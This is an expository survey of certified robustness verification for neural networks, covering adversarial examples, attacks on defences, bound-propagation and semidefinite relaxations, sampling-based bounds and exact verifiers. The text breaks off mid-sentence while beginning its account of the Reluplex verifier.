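# Robustness verification of deep neural networks for safety-critical use: certification methods and how tight their bounds are

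## What it means to certify a network's robustness

Robustness verification means trying to prove that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input within a stated range of disturbance, including inputs nobody has tried. The disturbance may be sensor noise or deliberate manipulation. The field grew out of work on image classifiers in the 2010s, and much of the interest in it comes from engineers who want to use neural networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure or kill.

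Most certification methods compute a bound, a guaranteed limit on how bad the worst case can be. The proof succeeds if that limit is acceptable. If the bound is loose, meaning much more pessimistic than the true worst case, the proof can fail even when the network is robust. An engineer who sees only the failed proof cannot tell whether the bound is loose or the network is fragile.

### Classifiers, scores and adversarial examples

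A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and computes a score, often called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A neural network computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of more than twenty verification and training methods, describes one common design, the feed-forward ReLU network. Its nonlinear function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit, or neuron, is one such function together with the weighted sum it takes as input. Without the kink at zero, the whole network would be a single linear formula and easy to verify.

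Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the common assumption in computer vision that a tiny change to an image does not alter its class. They took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, measured as Euclidean distance, that made the network assign that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but a person could hardly distinguish from the original. They called these images adversarial examples.

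Their paper compared deliberately chosen changes with random noise on a small network for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The chosen changes, averaging 0.065 per pixel, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, produced an error rate of 0%. The dangerous inputs are therefore so rare that testing with random noise will seldom find them, but a directed search finds them easily.

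Biggio and others had shown, independently of Szegedy's group, that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in much the same way, according to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial that Battista Biggio co-wrote. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause, although many readers had taken the finding for a flaw of deep networks. The definition of an adversarial example has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes it as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, for which the model gives the wrong output.

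### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Most strong attacks follow the gradient. They compute how the network's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, move every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times without leaving the permitted range. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can measure the change and run the network on the result. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because attacks are heuristic and can miss some (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). The share of test inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robustness.

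*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how far above the truth such a limit can lie. It re-examined nine papers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that reported robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients. Some of these defences passed the image through a step with no usable derivative, and others added randomness. This made the attacker's gradient useless but did not remove the adversarial examples. To get around a step with no usable derivative, the attacker runs it as usual on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation is one that returns its input unchanged. With this and two related techniques, the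 researchers broke six of the defences completely and one partially. Taken on their own, the six fell to accuracies between 0% and 9%.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed for each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen more published defences whose developers had attempted such tests, and found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported very little robustness in another new defence and warned that running a standard package of attacks is not sufficient evidence of robustness. It also cautions that the attacks themselves have bugs, including one that would have let the changes grow to several times the permitted size.

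An attack may stop working even though the network has as many adversarial inputs as before, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already pointed out for masked gradients. An unproved defence is not necessarily weak, though. The best known of the nine defences from 2018 was adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to invalidate the claims made for it. Brau and colleagues insist that whether a network is robust is a separate question from whether anyone can prove it. They also give the opposite case of a linear classifier, where proof is trivial because a formula gives the distance to the nearest change of class, but that distance may be tiny.

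### Perturbation sets, margins and certificates

A robustness proof must specify exactly which disturbances it covers. This set of disturbances is called the perturbation set, and it is usually a ball of radius ε (epsilon) around the original input x. In an ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate may change by at most ε, independently of the others. In an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. With two inputs, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.031, about eight of the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. These sets are convenient to compute with but only loosely related to the changes that affect camera images in practice. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually puts it far outside such a ball, even though a person still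 sees the same thing in it.

The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. In symbols, with s for the scores and y for the correct class,

m(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′), taken over all classes j other than y.

The prediction is right when the margin m is positive. A network is locally robust at x if m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the perturbation set, that is, if the smallest margin over the set is positive. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem in which only the sign of the minimum matters. A certificate is a mathematical proof that this minimum is positive or, more generally, that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distinguishes these deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones, which have a small, stated chance of being wrong.

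Such a statement covers only the neighbourhood of one input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers would ideally like to know about all the relevant neighbourhoods, but certificates for a thousand test images do not cover the next image from the camera. The definition above also uses the correct class, which is known during testing but not in operation. In operation, one can certify only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if the network is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

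### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation set and tries to determine whether the network is robust to those perturbations of the input. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible answers: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness usually refers to a network computed in exact real numbers, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes from the deployed network with its rounded arithmetic.

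Complete verifiers can be slow, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with network size. Incomplete verifiers save time by using a relaxation, which replaces the set of values the network can reach with a larger, simpler set. They then look for the smallest margin over that set. Because the larger set contains the true one, the result is at most the true minimum. A positive result therefore certifies robustness, but a negative one can mean either that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose, and the user cannot tell which. Tightness is how close the computed bound is to the true worst case.

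In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) call a method "complete" only if it returns exact bounds in all cases. The usual meaning, which is used below, is weaker. It requires only that the method always determine whether the network is robust, and a somewhat loose bound can do that if its sign is right.

### The regulator's meaning of the word

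Engineers in regulated industries use "certification" differently. The European Union's basic law on civil aviation safety, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), defines it as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The certificate is the document that attests this. Under Article 11, an aircraft design needs a type certificate, which the applicant obtains by demonstrating that the design complies with the rules that apply to it and has no feature that makes it unsafe to operate. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the word similarly, for a third party's written assurance of conformity. The review, which covered 217 papers, reported that no method of certifying machine-learning software in that sense existed at the time.

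A researcher can truthfully call a neural network for aircraft certified even if no regulator has examined it. Regulators judge a product in its intended use, and a robustness proof could be at most one part of the evidence they consider. From here on, "certificate" means only the mathematical proof, and "approval" means a regulator's permission to put a product into service.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

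Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2. Both are 0 when nothing disturbs them, and the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball around that point, so each may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Two ReLU units follow:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

There are two classes. The correct one has a constant score of 2.5 and the other has the score h1 + h2, which makes the margin

m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

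Without disturbance, the margin is 2.5. The worst case occurs where h1 + h2 is largest in the square. Each of the two units is either on, when its input is positive, or off, so there are four cases.

| Units that are on | h1 + h2 equals | Largest value in the square |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 | 2ε |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 | 2ε |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 | 2ε |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The sum never exceeds 2ε. It reaches that value along the entire edge where x1 = ε, because there (ε + x2) + (ε − x2) = 2ε whatever x2 may be. The true worst-case margin is therefore

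2.5 − 2ε.

At ε = 1 the margin is at least 0.5 and the network is robust. At ε = 1.25 it reaches zero and the two scores tie. The exact radius is thus 1.25, and any smaller disturbance leaves the prediction unchanged. (An ℓ2 ball gives the same answer in this instance, since the point x1 = ε, x2 = 0 belongs to both shapes.)

Networks of realistic size share two features with the example. The first is unstable units, whose inputs can be either negative or positive within the perturbation set. Both units in the example are unstable because their inputs range from −2ε to 2ε. If the first unit were ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3), its input at ε = 1 would stay between 1 and 5, so the unit would always be on and would not need to be split into cases. The second feature is that each unstable unit can double the number of cases. Two units give four cases and a hundred could give more than 10^30, so nobody verifies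 a large network with a table like the one above.

The units also depend on each other. Each can reach 2ε, but h1 does so only in the corner x1 = x2 = ε, where h2 is zero. A method that bounds the two separately does not account for this, so its bounds are somewhat looser.

The example also shows the weakness of attacks. When ε is 1.3, slightly beyond the exact radius, adversarial inputs exist but occupy about 2% of the square, in a thin strip along one edge. Twenty random points would all miss the strip about two-thirds of the time. A gradient search does better from most starting points. But in a quarter of the square, both units are off, so the margin is a constant 2.5, the gradient is zero, and a search that starts there does not move.

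### Four ways to measure tightness

The most direct measure of a bound's tightness is the gap between it and the exact minimum. If a verifier returned a lower bound of 0.3 for the example at ε = 1, the gap would be 0.2. However, the exact minimum is infeasible to compute for most networks of practical size. Researchers can still compare two bounds on the same input, but according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026), they seldom do because this gives only relative tightness. Even when the exact minimum is known, the size of the gap has no fixed meaning. Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing any prediction. The gap also doesn't show whether the proof succeeded. A bound of 0.1 certifies the network at ε = 1 and a bound of −0.1 does not, although the two are nearly equally tight.

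Distances in the input space avoid the problem of scale. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which a method proves a given prediction robust, and it can never exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The smallest adversarial change found by an attack gives an upper bound on that distance. Suppose that in the example, where the true distance is 1.25, a verifier certifies a radius of 1.0 and an attack finds a change of size 1.3. The gap is 0.3, of which 0.25 comes from the verifier and 0.05 from the attack. A researcher who does not know the true distance can calculate the total gap but not how much comes from each. Averages over many inputs can also mislead, because a few inputs with very large radii can offset many with radii near zero.

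Published work more often compares certified accuracy with attacked accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at a given ε. Attacked accuracy is the share still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried. The true robust accuracy lies between them. The two figures are easy to compare across methods, but they combine the effects of several factors. Maleki and Adibi give an example using MNIST handwritten digits, where the upper limit on robust accuracy was 48%. A verifier that needs little computation certified 14% of the inputs, a tighter one that needs more certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. In theory, the tighter verifier should have certified every input that the other did, but it failed to converge on some inputs, so its 22% reflected the solver's behaviour as well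 as the quality of the bound.

A small difference between certified and attacked accuracy does not prove that a network is good. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust, but on ten equally common classes its certified, attacked and ordinary accuracy are all 10%. Real networks are not this extreme, but those trained to be easy to verify generally lose accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that a single pair of figures is misleading, and that researchers should report the full range of trade-offs a training method can reach.

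The share of inputs that can be certified depends partly on the random seed used in training, but few papers report this variation. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. Their ordinary accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the share of inputs certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The eleven earlier papers they surveyed claimed improvements of 2 to 10 points, all without confidence intervals. The comparison is a little unfair to those papers because Le and Cao used ordinary training and only a hundred test inputs per network, and the spread was widest at the value of ε where about half the proofs succeed. Networks trained for provability may vary less. Still, a difference of a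 few points between two single networks is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The last measure is the share of questions that a verifier settles within a time limit. It suits complete verifiers, which would answer every question exactly given enough time, and which loose bounds make slower. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per question because competition results suggested that the leading verifier solves few more after that. They could not obtain the competition's graphics processor, so they used a quarter of a newer one with similar nominal speed. Such choices affect the percentage, but readers cannot infer them from it. The count also usually includes questions that end in a counterexample, which an attack can find without computing any bound.

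The share depends most on which questions people ask. In the example, very crude bounds are enough at ε = 0.1, where the true minimum is 2.3, and almost any attack succeeds at ε = 3. At ε = 1.24 the true minimum is 0.02, so only a nearly exact method can prove the network robust. A loose verifier and a tight one would get the same score on a benchmark of only easy cases.

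## How fast methods compute a bound

Incomplete methods avoid listing the cases by replacing each ReLU, or a group of them, with a convex set that is easier to optimise over. At ε = 1, the true worst-case margin of the example network is 0.5, and these methods give bounds ranging from −1.5 to the exact 0.5. The bounds differ because of how well each method accounts for both neurons depending on the same two inputs.

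### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method computes a range for every neuron, one layer after another. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes it as two repeated steps. Take a neuron with weights w_j and constant b, whose inputs lie between l_j and u_j. The smallest value its weighted sum can take is

b + (sum of w_j·l_j over the positive weights) + (sum of w_j·u_j over the negative weights),

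and swapping l_j and u_j gives the largest. The second step applies ReLU to both ends of this range, which is valid because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The calculation costs roughly as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 2. The bound on h1 + h2 is therefore 4, twice the true maximum, and the margin bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The two ranges are exact, but the method adds them as if both neurons could reach 2 at the same input. In a deep network, the method makes this kind of error at every layer.

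### The triangle relaxation

Consider a single unstable ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. Its graph is a bent line, and the smallest convex set containing that line is a triangle with three sides:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) credit this relaxation to Ehlers (2017). A stable ReLU needs no triangle because it is either y = z or y = 0 over the whole range.

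The verifier keeps the equations for the weighted sums unchanged and replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle. Minimising the margin is then a linear program, for which efficient solvers exist. The program's size is proportional to the number of neurons (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper side is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both neurons gives

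h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x2 cancels, so the linear program no longer combines two incompatible values of it, and the margin bound improves to −0.5. The remaining error arises within each triangle. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5.

To draw the triangle, the verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and finding good values for them means solving smaller verification problems. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may require millions of these problems. Solving a linear program for each one is too slow, so most fast verifiers use a simplified version.

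### Propagating linear bounds backwards

The simplification keeps only two lines for each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line gives y ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. With only two lines per neuron, the verifier can substitute backward from the output to the input and no longer needs a solver. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the best-known methods of this kind. Salman and colleagues place them in one framework with the slightly older Fast-Lin and DeepZ, which require the lower line to be parallel to the upper one.

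Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through CROWN on a network with two hidden layers. Its inputs are x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3], and its first layer is

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(−3·x1 + 4·x2).

The second layer computes p = 4·h1 − 2·h2 and q = 2·h1 + h2, and the output is

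f = −2·ReLU(p) + ReLU(q).

Interval propagation puts p between −36 and 28 and q between 0 and 32. Since q is never negative, its ReLU has no effect. The lower bound on f then takes four steps:

1. ReLU(p) has a negative coefficient in f, so the worst case is a large value, and the verifier inserts the upper line, 0.4375·p + 15.75.
2. It writes out p and q, which gives f ≥ −1.5·h1 + 2.75·h2 − 31.5.
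3. Now h1 has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line. The coefficient of h2 is positive, so h2 takes its lower line, here with slope 0.
4. The result involves only the inputs: f ≥ −1.75·x1 − 0.875·x2 − 35.9. This is smallest at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, where it equals −42.

The exact minimum is −33, and interval propagation gives −56. For an ℓ∞ ball, the last step is always to take the value at the centre and subtract ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For an ℓ2 ball, the last step uses the Euclidean length of the list of coefficients instead of that sum.

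On the first example, backward substitution gives margin ≥ 0.5 − x1, and therefore a lower bound of −0.5, the same as the linear program. In general, the linear program is at least as tight because it can use both lower sides of each triangle at once.

One backward pass uses each weight matrix once, so *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the amount of computation as the number of passes times the number of weights. But to compute tight ranges for the hidden neurons as well, a verifier must start a new pass at every layer, which makes the run time quadratic in depth, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026). CROWN-IBP is a faster compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and a single backward pass for the output. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable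 Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation scales in practice to networks with millions of neurons.

### Optimising the lower slopes

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. Early methods set α by a simple rule, such as choosing the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. That rule doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. α-CROWN instead adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Every intermediate choice is sound, so the user can stop at any time and still have a proven bound.

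In the network above, the upper bound on p = 4·h1 − 2·h2 depends on the slope of the lower line for h2. A slope of 0 gives 28, the same as intervals, and a slope of 1 gives 38.7. The best slope, about 0.29, gives 24.5, while the true maximum is 22. In the first example, the slopes of the lower lines make no difference because the margin subtracts both neurons, so only their upper lines matter.

Chiu and colleagues divide the looseness of bound propagation into two parts. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the values that reach a layer of ReLUs in a larger, simpler shape. Functional loss comes from using straight lines that are not the best possible over that shape. They show that α-CROWN, which encloses the values in a box, has no functional loss at a given layer because its best slopes recover the exact minimum over the box, so all the loss at that layer is geometric. In the first example,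 the inputs to the two ReLUs form a diamond, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The box around it runs from −2 to 2 in both directions and has twice the area.

### Treating several neurons together

Joint relaxations use the shape of that diamond. The sum h1 + h2 equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, one for each of the four cases. None of these exceeds x1 + 1 anywhere in the square, so

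h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This is the true maximum, and the margin bound of 0.5 is exact. The two triangles gave x1 + 2, so the joint inequality reduces the error by 1.

The first method of this kind was k-ReLU, which takes up to k unstable neurons at a time and computes constraints that link their inputs and outputs. PRIMA, a later method, approximates the joint convex set instead of computing it exactly. Both need information about how the neurons' inputs are related to tighten the bound. If the only constraint on z1 and z2 is that they lie in a box, the smallest joint convex set is the product of the two triangles, so the bound doesn't improve. Mao and colleagues note that k-ReLU sometimes reduces to the triangle relaxation.

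The amount of computation rises quickly with group size. A hundred unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group of k neurons has up to 2^k cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore computes joint bounds only for a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons. It reports favourable results compared with existing bound-tightening methods in Marabou, an established verifier.

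Tjandraatmadja and colleagues improved on the triangle while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only the weighted sum of its inputs, whereas their method uses each input separately. For the example this gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding the two gives the exact answer, 2. A neuron may need exponentially many such inequalities, but the verifier can add them only as needed, because finding one that a proposed solution violates takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The example suits this method because its neurons take their inputs directly from a square, which the method represents exactly, but the inputs to a deeper layer seldom fill a box.

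### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations describe ReLU using a quadratic constraint. For input z, the output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, since y equals either 0 or z. The verifier replaces each product of variables in the last condition with a new unknown and arranges the unknowns in a matrix. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. The verifier can then constrain squares, and therefore Euclidean distances, which separate ranges for each variable cannot express.

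For the example, y(y − z) = 0 implies (y − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding this up for the two neurons gives

(h1 − z1/2)² + (h2 − z2/2)² = (x1² + x2²)/2.

On the square at ε = 1, the right side is at most 1. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41. This bound is tighter than the triangle's but not exact. On the disc of the same radius, the right side is at most 1/2, so the bound becomes x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact, while the triangle gives 2.41.

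| Method | Bound on h1 + h2 at ε = 1 | Margin bound | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 | two runs of the network |
| Triangle, CROWN, α-CROWN | 3 | −0.5 | 0.833 | a linear program, or backward passes |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 0.09 | 1.036 | prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons |
| Joint relaxation | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | grows steeply with group size |

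Chiu and colleagues give the limit of 10,000 neurons and note that the same relaxation also takes too much computation to use for finding the ranges of hidden neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids this problem by taking only linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation and using them in ordinary backward propagation. When the values entering a layer of n ReLUs form a ball around zero, these bounds can be tighter than those of plain bound propagation by a factor of up to √n, because the box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does.

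Multiplying by a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, which can be far too wide if the tilted one is narrow. Chiu and colleagues, some of whom also developed SDP-CROWN, keep the tilted shape and adjust the slopes of the linear bounds to suit it. They report that certified accuracy improves by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations in ℓ2 balls. All five were trained without a limit on their sensitivity to the input, and SDP-CROWN's enclosure works worst on such networks.

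### Why errors build up with depth

The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). This is r/2 for a neuron with range [−r, r] and zero for a stable neuron. Tang proves that when the upper and lower lines are parallel, the total error of a bound is at most the sum of these gaps over all layers, each multiplied by the size of the coefficient that links the neuron to the output. Only unstable neurons contribute to this sum.

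These contributions are not independent. If a bound is too wide at one layer, the ranges at the next layer are too wide as well. Wider ranges make the gaps taller, and they also turn some neurons from stable to unstable, at least as far as the verifier can tell. A larger ε has the same two effects, which is why bounds often deteriorate much faster than in proportion to ε. (The example is too small to show this, as both of its neurons are unstable at every ε.)

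Whether the error grows or shrinks with depth depends on the weights. In a preliminary preprint, Tang analyses networks in which every layer has d neurons and every weight equals 1/d^p. Each layer multiplies the error by d^(1 − p). With a hundred neurons per layer, p = 1.5 divides the error by ten at each layer and p = 0.5 multiplies it by ten. Real networks have weights of both signs, so this example is only illustrative. Tang also constructs networks for which stopping the backward pass at a hidden layer, and using the ranges already computed there, gives a much tighter bound than going all the way back to the input. A verifier can guard against this by computing both ranges for a neuron and keeping their intersection.

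The ranges of hidden neurons are usually called intermediate bounds, and they can greatly affect the final bound. The table shows this effect in the network of Marzari and colleagues. Only the upper bound on p changes, and the backward substitution is the same each time.

| Source of the upper bound on p | Upper bound on p | Resulting lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 28 | −42.0 |
| Optimised slope | 24.5 | −37.8 |
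| Exact | 22 | −34.6 |

The exact minimum of f is −33. Correcting a single number at a single hidden neuron therefore removes more than four-fifths of the error.

### Tightening the intermediate bounds

Most verifiers compute the intermediate bounds only once. Complete verifiers split a question into many subproblems, and hidden neurons typically outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating the intermediate bounds for every subproblem takes far more computation than bounding the outputs alone. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates them with less computation. Backward propagation expresses its bounds as linear functions of the input, and the verifier can reuse these functions to discard parts of the perturbation set that no longer matter.

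The idea can prove the first example using only the triangle relaxation. At ε = 1, the relaxation gave margin ≥ 0.5 − x1, so any adversarial input must have x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier shrinks the square to the part where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1. There, both neurons have inputs between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. The margin in this region is at least 0.1, so no adversarial input exists.

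Zhou and colleagues have two versions, both sound. The first shrinks the box of inputs, as above, and recalculates every neuron's range from the stored linear functions. In a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new propagation. The second version is tighter and optimises each neuron's bound directly under the extra constraints. A general-purpose linear-programming solver, cut off after ten iterations, was more than 880 times slower and about equally accurate. In the best case they report, the number of subproblems fell by 96%.

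### Smooth activations and attention

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and the same method works if one can place a line above and a line below the function over the range [l, u]. Where the curve bends upwards throughout the range, the chord between the end points lies above it and any tangent lies below, and where it bends downwards, the reverse holds. An S-shaped function such as tanh may bend both ways within one range. Salman and colleagues show that its tightest convex relaxation then consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve itself, so two lines can only approximate it. Unlike with ReLU, the error is not confined to unstable neurons, because these curves are not exactly straight over any range.

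Such rules are harder to apply to more complicated functions such as GELU and Swish. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that generate candidate lines by sampling and linear programming, then use an automated theorem prover to check that each is valid. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* extends the adjustable lines of α-CROWN to activation functions other than ReLU.

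Transformers, the architecture of current language models, pose a further problem in their attention layers. An attention layer multiplies pairs of vectors to obtain scores, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors. Both multiplications involve two quantities that vary with the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies a varying quantity by a fixed weight. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual way to bound a score, which is to bound each product in the sum separately and add the bounds. This ignores any relation between the two factors of a product. If both factors range from −1 to 1 and are always equal, their product is never negative, but a bound that treats them separately allows −1. A score may be the sum of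 dozens of such products.

For softmax, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) replaces the usual linear approximation with an exact calculation. Given a separate range for each score, it finds the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of a set of fixed numbers. Raising one score while holding the others fixed always moves the average in the same direction, so the worst case has every score at one end of its range. For example, if the numbers are 0 and 1 and the scores lie between −1 and 1, the smallest possible average is about 0.12. The exact calculation removes the error from the softmax step itself. According to the paper, any further tightening has to use information that the separate ranges discard, such as correlations between the scores.

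### Sampling in place of proof

Marzari and colleagues tighten the intermediate bounds but give up soundness. Their method, PT-LiRPA, draws random inputs from the perturbation set, runs the network on each and records the smallest and largest value at every hidden neuron. It then builds the usual upper and lower lines from these observed ranges. An observed range is never wider than the true one and may be narrower, so the lines may exclude values that the network can reach.

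Methods that estimate neuron ranges from samples offer two probabilistic guarantees. Under the weaker one, the estimated ranges hold, with a chosen confidence, for at least a chosen fraction of the perturbation set. For one neuron, 4,603 samples give 99% confidence that the range covers at least 99.9% of the inputs. This guarantee is little help against an attacker, who can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

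The stronger guarantee covers every input in the set. To obtain it, the method widens each neuron's observed range by an amount estimated from the spacing of the most extreme samples. For a network with m neurons, the final bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2mp, where p is the error probability allowed at each end of each neuron's range. This probability depends on an assumption about how the values are distributed near their extremes. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition behind that assumption, and the proposed fix is to split the neurons into linear pieces.

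The bound depends heavily on this assumption when the input has many dimensions. For example, a first-layer neuron that adds up 784 pixels, as many as an MNIST image has, with equal weights reaches its maximum only if every pixel is at its upper limit. The largest of 350,000 random samples, the number used in most of the experiments, would typically get less than a tenth of the way from the centre of the neuron's range to that maximum, and the estimated correction has to make up the rest. The guarantee also depends on p. Marzari and colleagues set p = 0.01 in their test of accuracy at hidden neurons. In a network of a thousand neurons, this makes 1 − 2mp negative, so it guarantees nothing about the network as a whole. For their comparison of certified radii, they required 1 − 2mp to be at least 0.99, which for a thousand neurons means a p of no more than five in a million.

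In that comparison, which used ten images per network, adding the sampled ranges to CROWN raised the average certified radius by factors of 1.6 to 3.6. On one MNIST network, the radius rose from 0.036 to 0.056. Newer methods such as α-CROWN, which start from tighter ranges, gained less, but still at least a factor of 1.5. Sampling took less than a second in total for each network. In a check on one network and one input, the resulting output ranges contained the exact ones for all ten classes and were tighter than those of α-CROWN.

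A radius of 0.056 from PT-LiRPA means only that there is probably no adversarial example within that distance, if the assumption about extreme values holds. PT-LiRPA's larger radii are therefore not certificates in the sense used here. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to proofs, for cases where sound verifiers run out of time.

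## How exact verifiers settle a question

A complete verifier has to decide cases such as the example network at ε = 1, where the triangle relaxation gives a margin bound of −0.5 although the true minimum is 0.5. Only unstable ReLUs cause this error, and a ReLU that the verifier has fixed as on or off needs no relaxation. Satisfiability solving, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound all use this fact, and differ mainly in how they choose which neurons to fix and how much work they do for each choice.

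### Satisfiability solving

A satisfiability solver looks for an input in the perturbation set whose margin is zero or negative. If it finds one, the network is not robust, and if it shows that none exists, the network is. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017 and tried out on collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, does this with an extended version of the simplex procedure, the classical algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU two variables, z for the input and y for the output, and at first ignores the rule that y = max(z, 0). It then works as follows:

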